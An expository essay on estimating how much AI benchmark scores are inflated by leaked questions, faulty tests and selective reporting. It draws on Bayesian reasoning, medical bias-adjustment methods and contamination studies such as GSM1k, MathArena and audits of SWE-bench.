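So far the score has been either high or not, and the model either capable or not. Often an evaluator wants to know how well the model would really do. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, define a gap between a model's accuracy on a benchmark and its accuracy on an idealised version with as little contamination as possible. This gap is the inflation, and what remains without it is the model's true score:

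true score = reported score − inflation

If we knew how many of the questions had leaked, we could work out the inflation. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a formula for benchmarks in which some questions are faulty, and the same algebra works for leaked questions. The reported score is the average of the model's success rates on leaked and unleaked questions, weighted by the number of each. Suppose 30% of the chemistry problems leaked and the model solves 95% of those. Then 0.60 = 0.7 × true score + 0.3 × 0.95, so the true score is 45% and the inflation is 15 points. The model comes close to meeting the evaluator's definition of capable but does not meet it.

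If she knows only that no more than 30% of the problems leaked, she can still calculate limits on the true score. In the worst case, the full 30% leaked and the model solved every leaked problem, which puts the true score at about 43%. In the best case, nothing leaked and the true score is 60%. These limits leave out luck, which adds some uncertainty at both ends.

Under the formula, the same leak raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's, because the weak model would have failed more of the leaked questions on its own. A model with a true score of 45% gains 15 points, while one with a true score of 20% would gain 22.5.

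Adding questions to the benchmark would reduce the effect of luck but not the inflation. In an illustration by Zheng and colleagues, a model solves 80% of the sound questions and 50% of the faulty ones, which make up 6% of the test. Its expected score is 78.2%, so the bias here is 1.8 points downward. With 500 questions, the margin of error from chance is about 3.6 points. With 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks to 0.8 points, but the bias is still 1.8 points.

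The evaluator doesn't know whether anything leaked, so she should give some probability to an inflation of exactly zero and spread the rest over positive amounts. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chemistry model's true score can only be 20%, 40% or 60%, and that luck plays no part. She gives an 80% probability to no inflation, 12% to 20 points and 8% to 40 points. For each true score, she multiplies its prior by the probability of the inflation that would raise it to the reported 60%. She then divides each product by their sum, which is 12.6%.

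| True score | Prior | Inflation needed | Probability of that inflation | Product | Probability after the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | none | 80% | 4.0% | 32% |
| 40% | 25% | 20 points | 12% | 3.0% | 24% |
| 20% | 70% | 40 points | 8% | 5.6% | 44% |

Her average estimate of the true score rose from 27% before the announcement to about 37%, still far below the reported 60%.

Her estimate should be lower than 54.4%, which is the reported score minus the 5.6 points of inflation she expected on average. She thought weak models were far more common than strong ones, so a strong result is more likely to come from a weak model with a large inflation than the 8% alone would suggest. Subtracting the average would be correct if she had considered all three true scores equally likely beforehand.

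The average of 37% can be misleading too, since it is not one of the likely values. Either the reported score is genuine and the true score is 60%, or it was inflated and the true score is 40% or less. If the decision depends on whether the model can solve 60% of such problems, the evaluator should use the probability that it can, which is 32%. This is higher than the 15% in the earlier table, partly because a compromise may now add too few points to reach 60%, and partly because we have ignored luck by assuming that a capable model always scores 60% on a clean test.

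### How medical researchers adjust for bias

Medical researchers have long had to combine studies they only partly trust. A common approach is to set a minimum standard, discard the studies that fall below it and take the rest at face value. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, object that the cutoff is arbitrary, can exclude useful evidence, and leaves the biases in the remaining studies uncorrected. They instead treat each reported effect as the true effect plus a bias of uncertain size.

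They tried this on a treatment for pregnant women whose blood is Rhesus negative. If a woman in this group carries a Rhesus-positive baby, she may develop antibodies that endanger later pregnancies. Injections of a blood product called anti-D can prevent this. Only one of eight studies of routine injections during pregnancy was a randomised trial. Many compared treated women with women from earlier years, who may have differed in other ways.

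For each possible bias in each study, the four researchers asked themselves what apparent effect it might produce even if the treatment did nothing. Each marked a range they thought was twice as likely to contain the answer as not. (They used a separate question for biases that would exaggerate or shrink a real effect in proportion to its size.) They then shifted the study's result by the average expected bias and widened its margin of error to reflect their uncertainty about it.

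In one Swedish study, the odds of developing antibodies were 0.24 times as high among treated women as among untreated women (95% confidence interval 0.05–1.10). Adjusting for biases that do not depend on the size of the effect changed the odds ratio to 0.39 and the interval to 0.05–3.04, so that study alone provided very little evidence. For all eight studies together, adjusting for every kind of bias changed the ratio from 0.28 (0.17–0.46) to 0.25 (0.11–0.56). The variance of the combined estimate, on a logarithmic scale, almost tripled, but there was still strong evidence that the treatment worked.

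The combined estimate moved slightly further from "no effect" because some of the flaws had made the benefit look smaller. Flaws can also lower benchmark scores, as FrontierMath's faulty answer key did, so an evaluator who adjusts a score for leaks should also adjust it for these errors.

The adjustment also had the greatest effect on the most precise studies, much as doubt about a benchmark weakens a score most when the test is very hard to pass by luck. The largest study's standard error almost doubled when the researchers allowed for the biases that do not depend on the size of the effect. Adding patients reduces the uncertainty due to chance but not the uncertainty about bias, which soon becomes the larger of the two.

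A simpler method is to give each study a fixed weight according to its design. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best in which randomised trials get a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and case series 0.2. An evaluator could likewise give half weight to any benchmark the developer paid for. But as Turner and colleagues point out, weighting by quality doesn't account for the direction of a bias. A developer's access to a test is much more likely to raise its score than to lower it, so the evaluator should lower her estimate as well as widen her margin of error.

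Nearly every study in the anti-D analysis had some flaw, so it made sense to spread the bias smoothly over a range. A benchmark leak, however, either happened or didn't, and later methods come closer to this case. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* treats trials with a low risk of bias as unbiased and adds an uncertain bias to the others. Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis*, also allow for uncertainty about whether a study is biased at all. In their model, a study with an unclear risk of bias has some probability of being unbiased, just as the evaluator's chemistry benchmark has some probability of no inflation.

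Jung and Aloe applied their method to 76 studies of co-teaching, in which two or more teachers share a class. The results were highly sensitive to the probability of bias they assumed at the start. A bad assumption was hard to correct from the data, since studies could disagree because some were biased or because co-teaching works better in some schools than in others. An analysis that ignored bias predicted the reported results better, but this is a weak reason to ignore bias, since the reported results would include any bias there was. Jung and Aloe used ratings of how well researchers had conducted each study to choose a sensible starting probability.

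Unlike someone with 76 studies, an evaluator with a single benchmark score can't estimate q from her data. She has to take a starting value from outside evidence about how often scores are inflated, though a surprising score should then change her view of whether the test was compromised. Until she has that evidence, she should repeat the calculation with several values of q and report all the results. If she would make the same decision at 5% and at 20%, she doesn't need to know which is right.

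### Discounting the evidence with a power prior

Statisticians who only partly trust data from earlier studies can also include them in a new analysis at reduced weight, using the power prior that Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. This method raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains that a power of 0 discards the old data, while a power of 1 gives them the same weight as the new data.

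For the chemistry benchmark, this means raising the likelihood ratio for a clean test to some power w. If w is 0.3, the ratio of 50 becomes 50^0.3, or about 3.2. The evaluator got nearly the same ratio, 3.3, by setting q at 20%, so the two methods may seem interchangeable.

They are not interchangeable, because a power prior has no ceiling. Suppose again that a harder test reduces the chance of a lucky high score, first to one in 1,000 and then to one in 10,000, while nothing else changes:

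| Chance of a lucky high score | Likelihood ratio if the test is clean | With a power of 0.3 | With q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 12.9 | 3.5 |

With a power prior, a high score on a sufficiently hard test can outweigh any fixed discount. This would be a serious error if the developer might have had the answers, because a leaked answer key helps as much on the hardest test as on an easier one.

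The power prior suits cases where all of the evidence is somewhat less relevant, whereas a possible leak leaves the evidence either fully relevant or nearly worthless. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), the prior's inventors meant the power to express how much the old data differ from the current data. An evaluator might reasonably use a power prior for an honest score from an earlier version of a model, or from a benchmark whose problems only roughly resemble the tasks she cares about. The power prior is also related to the medical methods, because according to *ANPP* (2024), Chen and Ibrahim showed in 2006 that the power corresponds to an assumption about how much results vary from one study to another.

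Researchers who don't know which power to use can treat it as uncertain and let the new data influence it. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that the usual form of this method never gives the old data full weight, however much new data they agree with, although it can discard them completely. The formula with q doesn't have this limitation, because q can fall almost to zero if the evaluator obtains strong enough evidence that the chemistry test was clean. The company's score then regains nearly all of its original weight.

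## When should a surprising score cast doubt on the test instead?

The evaluator in the chemistry example had to choose q, the probability that the benchmark was compromised, before she saw the score. In that example, a compromised benchmark produces high scores more often than a clean one. So when the company announces that its model solved 60% of the problems, she should raise q as well as her estimate of the model's ability.

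### One score, two updates

With q at 20% and a 5% prior for capability, the 10,000 imaginary announcements included 1,876 high scores, 1,600 of them from compromised tests. A high score therefore raises her probability that the benchmark was compromised from 20% to 85%, but raises her probability that the model is capable only from 5% to 15%.

Her colleague agrees with her about everything except the model, which he gives a 50% chance of being capable. In his version of the 10,000 announcements, 2,800 of the 5,000 capable models score high, along with 840 of the 5,000 incapable ones. Compromised tests again account for 1,600 high scores, but now out of 3,640. After the announcement he puts the probability of a compromise at 44% and the probability that the model is capable at 77%. Other priors give these results:

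| Prior that the model is capable | Capable, after a high score | Compromised, after a high score (20% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 93% |
| 5% | 15% | 85% |
| 20% | 45% | 65% |
| 50% | 77% | 44% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% |

The size of the second update depends on how surprising the score would be if the test were clean. The evaluator put the probability of a high score on a clean test at 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3.5%. A compromised test gives a high score 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a compromise is about 23. Her colleague thought a clean test would give a high score 25.5% of the time, so his ratio is only about 3. With these numbers, anyone whose prior for capability was below about 39% should conclude that the test was more likely compromised than not.

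So the evaluator mainly learns that the benchmark is suspect, while her colleague mainly learns that the model is good, and neither has made a mistake. Their suspicions can even move in opposite directions if a compromise would usually add only a few points. Suppose b, the probability that a compromised test gives a high score, is 0.2 instead of 0.8. Her probability of a compromise then rises from 20% to 59%, while his falls to 16%, because he now thinks a clean test is more likely than a compromised one to produce such a score.

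### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed an extreme case of this in his 2003 textbook on probability. Soal and Bateman had reported in 1954 that Gloria Stewart tried to guess 37,100 cards by telepathy and got 9,410 right. Random guessing would get about one in five right, or 7,420, so her score was almost 26 standard deviations above chance. Jaynes calculates in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* that if chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, a reader who did not consider telepathy especially improbable beforehand would have to believe in it with a probability whose decimal form starts with more than 100 nines.

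Jaynes still did not believe in telepathy. Someone may have made errors in the records, Mrs Stewart may have used a small mirror, or the researchers may have left out her bad days or invented the whole experiment. Any of these could explain the reported numbers about as well as telepathy could, and he considered each more probable than telepathy before seeing the data. The data rule out chance, but they don't distinguish telepathy from deception (his word for all of these possibilities, innocent or not). A more spectacular result would have made chance even less plausible without making telepathy more likely relative to deception. Similarly, a high score on a very hard benchmark can rule out chance without showing whether the model is capable or the test is flawed.

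People who start with the same opinion of a claim can therefore move apart after seeing the same evidence. *Polarization and disagreement* cites a 2021 result by Henderson and Gebharter that this can happen when people differ only in how reliable they think their sources are. For example, suppose two people both give the chemistry model a 50% chance of being capable. One sets q at 5%, and the high score raises his estimate to 91%. The other believes that companies with capable models never compromise a test and that 80% of companies with incapable ones do, so the same score lowers her estimate to 44%.

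A high score counts against a model only under an assumption that strong, though a sensational claim can easily reduce trust in its source. Jaynes suggests that a weaker assumption is enough. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Converging and diverging views* (2009), he writes that if we think a claim less probable than deception, hearing someone make it has the opposite effect from the one intended. A reader of the blog correctly objected that an opponent's claim should still raise our belief slightly, as long as he is more likely to make it when it is true. The evaluator, for example, thought a compromise four times as probable as a capable model, and the score still raised her belief in the model.

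### Hume on miracles and Price on lotteries

The philosopher David Hume made this argument long before Jaynes. In his 1748 essay on miracles, he wrote that when someone claimed to have seen a dead man restored to life, he asked which was less likely, that the man had risen or that the witness was lying or mistaken, and rejected whichever would be the greater miracle. He thought that the more unusual the reported event was, the less the testimony was worth. He cited a Roman saying that some stories shouldn't be believed even from Cato, who was famous for his honesty.

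Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, replied to Hume that we are right to believe improbable reports, and that we do so all the time. Price had edited Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication in 1763, partly to refute Hume, according to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018). He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports that a woman has had triplets. Triplets are much rarer than mistakes in the newspaper, but Price said we should still give the report a two-thirds probability of being true. He also pointed out that any particular lottery result is extremely improbable beforehand, yet we believe it when almost anyone reports it.

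Both men were right about some cases. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher John Earman works out which ones, using two examples that Price discussed and the mathematician Laplace later analysed. In both examples, a witness reports wrongly one time in ten.

In the first example, someone draws one of 1,000 lottery tickets and the witness reports number 79. If another ticket was drawn, she would say "79" only if she made a mistake and also picked 79 from the 999 wrong numbers, which has a probability of about one in 10,000. She is therefore about 9,000 times as likely to report 79 if it was drawn as if it wasn't. The odds against 79 were 999 to 1 before her report, so the probability that it was drawn is now 90%, as Price said. It would be the same with a million tickets.

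In the other example, someone draws a ball from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, and the witness reports white. If the ball was black, the only mistake she could make is to report white, and she does so one time in ten. She is therefore only nine times as likely to report white when the ball is white as when it is black, and the probability that the ball was white is 1 in 112, or less than 1%. Here Hume is right that the improbability of the event counts against the report.

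The prior probability and the witness's rate of error are the same in both examples. The examples differ in how likely the witness would be to make this particular report if it were false, which depends partly on what the witness wants. Suppose the lottery witness has bet on 79 and says "79" whenever she reports wrongly. The probability that 79 was drawn then falls from 90% to 1 in 112. Price wrote that we would believe at once that ticket 1,500 was the first drawn but hesitate over ticket 1, because a surprising story tempts people to make it up. Likewise, friends who bet on a number should be warier when someone who knows of the bet reports that it came up than when a stranger does, since it is hard to see why a stranger would name that number unless it had come up.

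A high benchmark score is usually more like the white ball, because a leak or a selected run pushes the score up, and a high score is what the company hoped to announce. The lottery would be a better comparison if the only worry were a misprint, since a misprint could produce almost any number and would be unlikely to produce this one. Price's reasoning also applies when a company reports that its model did worse than a competitor's. The company had no reason to arrange that result, so readers can generally believe it even if they didn't expect it.

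### Where a prior can come from

Because so much depends on the prior, the evaluator should base it on more than a general impression of the company. She can look at the model's scores on other tests of the same ability, preferably tests the company had no part in, and at how other models do on the same problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pools 127 runs by many models from several developers. At least one run had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 problems had been solved in at least two groups. If one model can solve a problem, another probably can too, so a new model that solves many problems no other model can is unusual.

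The trend in earlier models' scores also helps show whether a new score is surprising. When Epoch published that analysis in October 2025, the best score it had seen on a single run was 29%, and its projection of past progress reached 70% in the first half of 2026. A reported 70% would have been surprising that October but roughly in line with the trend the following spring. People who ignore such trends tend to make worse forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025 in which the median was about right for FrontierMath but 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Based on explanations from a few dozen forecasters, the review's author suspected that the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because people had pointed to the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending the trend.

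A trend can also mislead, because if most of the earlier scores were inflated, an inflated new score will fit the trend and look unsurprising.

The evaluator can also use the model herself. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad describes giving o3-mini problems from KöMaL, a monthly competition for Hungarian schoolchildren. One asked whether a grasshopper could visit every positive integer exactly once while making a jump of every possible length exactly once. Five pupils aged about 14 or 15 had solved it that December. The model got even the final answer wrong every time he tried. The developer can't easily have prepared for direct use like this, but it covers few problems, and a model may not perform at its best in the ordinary chat interface.

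### Real breakthroughs look suspicious too

Once the evaluator has a prior, she can set a rule in advance, such as investigating any score that she would expect less than 5% of the time from a clean test. Under that rule she would investigate a score of 60%, since she gave it a 3.5% chance, but her colleague, who gave it 25.5%, would not.

Her rule flags all 1,876 high scores in the imaginary announcements. These include 1,520 from incapable models on compromised tests and 200 from capable models on clean tests. The companies behind those 200 did nothing wrong and had a real success to report, but the rule can't separate them from the rest because it depends only on how surprising the score is. She should treat a flagged score as a reason to investigate, not as a finding against the company.

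Science has many examples of true reports that looked too good. Jaynes recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed meteorites as folklore, and that they changed their minds after stones fell at Laigle in 1803 and left fragments for French scientists to study. He had a similar experience after he and a colleague, Larry Bretthorst, developed a better way to estimate the frequencies in signals such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance. He thinks people would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement in resolution. They truthfully claimed an improvement of several orders of magnitude, and people took them for charlatans. They won over the doubters by giving away the software so that anyone could try the method on data they chose.

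Epoch suggested checking which benchmark problems account for a gain in score. If a new model succeeds mostly on problems that earlier models had sometimes solved, it has become more reliable. If it solves many problems for the first time, Epoch would take that as a meaningful advance in capability. But a leaked answer key would also let a model solve problems for the first time, so the check can distinguish new ability from better reliability only after the evaluator has addressed a possible leak.

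ChatGPT Agent was the one model that stood out in Epoch's data. In 16 runs conducted by OpenAI, it solved 14 problems that no other model had, while GPT-5 solved only one new problem in 32 runs. Epoch's explanation was that only ChatGPT Agent could search the web, and that some FrontierMath problems require obscure knowledge, though none can simply be looked up. This is plausible and consistent with a real advantage in using sources, but we can't rule out from the list of solved problems alone that the model found something closer to an answer.

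### Reading too much into a score, and too little

A surprising score calls for caution even when there is no reason to doubt the test. The March 2025 essay on over-updating treated even an honest FrontierMath score as weak evidence that a model could write proofs. If the next model scored 60%, the essayist said, it might be far better at mathematics, or it might just be solving more of the problems that had turned out to be unexpectedly simple for AI, and he had no way of knowing which.

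In Epoch AI's analysis that October, GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems on a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Some model had already solved 57% of them, so a score near 60% could have come almost entirely from better reliability, which supports his caution. Another part of his argument looks weaker. OpenAI had reported similar scores for o3-mini on the hardest tier and on the whole benchmark, and he took this as a sign that FrontierMath gave little idea of how good a mathematician a model was. But across the runs Epoch collected, models solved a larger share of the problems in the easier tiers than in the harder ones, as one would expect if the tiers measure difficulty.

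His comparison with the Olympiad became outdated sooner. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. These were different models, so his observations about o3-mini still stand. But anyone who concluded from them that AI was years away from writing good proofs would have been wrong within four months.

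Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred on several AI benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU.

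An evaluator who takes her prior from experts may therefore be too suspicious. If her prior should have been 15% instead of 5%, then after a high score she should put the probability that the model is capable at 37% instead of 15%, and the probability of a compromise at 71% instead of 85%. Her suspicion also depends on whose forecasts she uses. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. An announcement in 2029 that a model had reached this level would seem slightly late to the median superforecaster but suspiciously early to the median member of the public.

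She shouldn't correct for the forecasters' whole error, though. They were predicting scores, and the institute judged them by the actual scores. If those scores were inflated, the error came partly from underestimating the inflation and only partly from underestimating the progress.

### Can a sceptic explain away any score?

If a surprising score can always count against the test, it seems a sceptic never has to change her mind. Hume came close to this position. He said he would accept that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days if every nation's records agreed on it. But he wouldn't have "the least inclination to believe" that Queen Elizabeth had died and come back a month later to rule for three more years, even if all the historians of England, the royal physicians and Parliament agreed that she had. He would conclude that her death had been faked.

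The evaluator can avoid this by writing down q before she sees the score and applying it to every company in a similar position, including those whose results she likes. The announcement may make her think of a new way the test could have been compromised. She can add it to q, but only at the probability she would have given it if someone had mentioned it the day before. According to Stigler, Price already saw a need to allow for hypotheses that people form only after seeing the data.

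The evaluator's doubt also has to imply a prediction. Suppose an outside laboratory writes a new set of equally hard chemistry problems that the company has never seen, and tests the same model on them. The evaluator gives the model an 8% chance of another high score, whereas someone who started from the same prior but took the first score at face value would give it 37%. If the model does get a high score, her probability that it is capable rises from 15% to 90%, and her probability that the original benchmark was compromised falls from 85% to 35%. If she thinks the new problems could have leaked too, she has to say how likely that is before the test. If she says 1%, a high score would still raise her probability that the model is capable to 83%.

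If no such result could change a sceptic's mind, she must have set her prior for capability at zero or be certain that every test is compromised. Earman makes the same point about Cato. For any witness who sometimes lies or makes mistakes, there is a story too improbable to believe on his word, but it doesn't follow that there is a story so improbable that no witness, however reliable, could make it credible. In the chemistry example, a single high score would convince the evaluator that the model is more likely capable than not, as long as she had reason to set q below about 2%.

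## How often are scores inflated, and by how much?

So far the evaluator has had little evidence for choosing q. The most useful outside evidence comes from researchers who test the same models on an old test and on newly written or collected questions of the same kind. If the two sets are equally hard, the drop in score from the old questions to the new ones estimates the inflation.

### Arithmetic problems written to match an old test

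The best-known study of this kind concerns GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Developers reported scores on it for years while the problems and answers were freely available online. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the new set, GSM1k, to GSM8k on the number of steps in a solution, the size of the answers and how often people got the problems right.

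Some models did clearly worse on the new problems. The largest drop was 13 points in the paper's first version and 8 in a later revision. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse at almost every size, which suggests that something in how those companies prepared their training data caused the drop. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could still solve many problems they can't have seen before.

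The researchers also checked how probable each model found the text of the old problems. Models that found it more probable tended to have larger drops, as we would expect if they had trained on it. But the relationship was loose, so memorised questions probably explain only part of the drops.

A small drop doesn't show that a strong model never saw the questions. If a model can solve 95% of such problems unaided, memorising every answer would add only 5 points. Chance also hides small inflations, since the margin of error on the difference between its two scores is about 3 points for a model that solves about 80% of the problems. GSM1k imitates the style of GSM8k, so the comparison would also miss any gain from practising that style.

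### Comparing problems by date

Mathematics contests produce new problems every year, so researchers can also compare models' scores on last year's contest with their scores on this year's. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) did this with the AIME, an American high-school contest with 30 problems a year, and used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between the years. Most models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results would predict. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, did nearly 60 points better.

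All the models answered the same 60 problems, so their scores would all have dropped if the 2025 problems happened to be harder for AI models than for teenagers. The agreement between so many models is therefore not strong evidence of contamination. The outlier's much larger drop is harder to explain this way, since the other models faced the same problems.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han, Gu and colleagues, 2024) sorted programming contest problems by the month in which they appeared. On problems from the practice site LeetCode, a coding model from DeepSeek did far worse on those published in or after September 2023 than on earlier ones, while OpenAI's models did about equally well from month to month. This difference matters for q because a test can be badly compromised for one model and hardly at all for another. Song and colleagues, who audited several models with 100 questions from one public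 test, also found that signs of contamination varied widely between models with similar scores.

An older result shows a much larger gap. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites 2024 work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two popular sets of short programming problems. Models did between 32% and 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. This gap probably overstates the inflation, because the kinds of problem most common online also tend to be easy.

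The same problem arises with larger software tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a collection of repair tasks that Microsoft researchers and others drew from recent reports of bugs in public code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the same harness for both, solved 43% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19% of the new tasks. The 24-point gap would measure inflation only if the two sets were equally hard, and they almost certainly weren't. People had checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and removed unclear or broken ones, whereas a program assembled the new set automatically. The model solved only slightly more, about 23%, of the new tasks from projects used in the original SWE-bench, so familiarity with those projects can't explain much of the gap. The rest could come from memorised fixes, easier tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or both.

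*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) found a more specific sign of memory. Models were given a bug description without the code and asked which file needed fixing. The best model named the right file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but no model got above 53% on tasks from projects outside the benchmark. The models evidently knew something about the benchmark's projects that wasn't in the bug descriptions. The difference between the two percentages doesn't measure how much scores are inflated, though, because naming a file is not the same as fixing a bug.

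### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its researchers had got two rival models and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 to reproduce details of the reference solutions. They had also audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The other 362 tasks may have faults too, but probably fewer, since models usually passed them.

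Ganhotra describes two kinds of faulty test. Narrow tests reject working solutions that differ from the reference solution in a detail the task doesn't specify, such as a function name. Wide tests check for behaviour the task doesn't require. A solution that does exactly what the task requires can fail either kind.

These faults lower scores while contamination raises them, so the two partly cancel. Suppose a model could solve 90% of the tasks if the tests were fair, but 16% of the tasks reject every honest solution. It would score about 76%. If it had also memorised enough of the hidden details to pass half of the faulty tasks, it would score about 84%. Someone who saw only that score might slightly underestimate the model, even though 8 points came from memory. The report's definition of inflation still applies if the "equally hard unseen questions" are also equally faulty.

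A faulty test can also help reveal contamination. A model is unlikely to guess an arbitrary function name, so if it uses the right one without being told, it has probably seen the solution or something based on it. One example is the Django parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to Ganhotra, five software engineers had reviewed the suspicious tasks in its public part, and OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks there were broken. The best score on that part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task rejected honest solutions, a model could score no more than about 70% without inside knowledge of the tests. A score of 80.3% therefore means that either some broken tasks accepted wrong solutions or the model had inside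 knowledge.

OpenAI published the overall results of its audits without saying which tasks had failed, so nobody outside the company can rescore models on the sound tasks alone. Developers admit that memory plays some part. Ganhotra points to a note about "evidence of memorization" beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score, and to a footnote in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, where the company reports that its own checks flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. An evaluator should therefore put the probability of some contamination on these tests close to 100%, though the size of its effect is much less certain.

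### When a ranking moved to private questions

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. In September 2026 it began giving more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm says that 60% of the weight in version 5, released on 27 October, comes from tests with private questions or held-out answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

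Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 55 on the previous version, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth of 215 models. On version 5 it scored 46 and reportedly dropped to ninth. Artificial Analysis' announcement confirms the score but does not give a rank. It lists five models from Anthropic and OpenAI and one from Google above 46, so Kimi could have been no higher than seventh. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, according to a headline beside Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), which would have moved Kimi down another place without any change in its score.

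The drop in Kimi's score is not a reliable measure of how much public questions had inflated its earlier score, because the firm also replaced or revised many of the tests. It removed one test of professional work, one of scientific programming and one of reading long documents, and it added tests of mergeable code and of scientific research in a command-line environment. Only 35% of the weight in version 5 belongs to tests that the firm carried over without announcing any changes to them. Some people did take the drop as a measure of inflation. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, argued that the new version had removed the inflation from scores that developers had earned by optimising for public questions. That conclusion would be reasonable if the firm had only replaced public questions with private ones of the same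 kind and difficulty.

The scores on individual tests also fit the explanation badly. By my calculation from the published scores and weights, four tests account for almost all of the 12 points between Kimi and the leader at the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5:

| Test | Private? | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
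| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | Yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

More than half of the gap comes from the two public tests. HLE-Diamond is a refined selection of questions from an older public exam. On the private programming test, IT之家 reports almost the same score for Kimi as for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranks above it overall. Kimi also scored higher than any other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Artificial Analysis does not list as private. But Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so a developer would have had less time to prepare for it than for an older test. The pattern therefore doesn't rule out that Moonshot tuned Kimi to the older tests.

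The physics test shows how changing the questions can by itself widen the gap between two models. The firm dropped 30 of the 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. Suppose Kimi and GPT-6 Astra, the leader on this test, could both solve those 30. They scored 45% and 72% on the remaining 40, a gap of 27 points, but on all 70 the gap would be only about 15 points. Removing easy questions makes a test better at separating strong models, even if no questions have leaked.

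Another part of the update comes closer to measuring contamination. The firm revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, by removing public questions and questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting errors. Models' scores on the test's own index fell by 2 points on average, with a median drop of 0.6. If public questions had greatly inflated most models' scores, the drop should have been larger, especially since removing easy questions would also lower scores. But this is only one test, and most of its questions had always been private.

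### Choosing the best of several versions

Selecting the best of several versions of a model can raise its score even when it has seen none of the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the rating by about 50 points, which means that a model would win 57% of votes against an equally good rival instead of 50%.

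The paper also reports a small experiment on the real site. The researchers submitted two identical copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference was pure luck, and a company that could test both copies would prefer to publish the higher score. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but submitting identical copies is a fair test whoever does it.

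The effect was much larger in a second experiment. The researchers trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar requests, with another model judging the answers. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. This suggests that companies with more access to Arena visitors' conversations could gain a great deal by training on them. Such a gain would be closer to distributional contamination than to selection.

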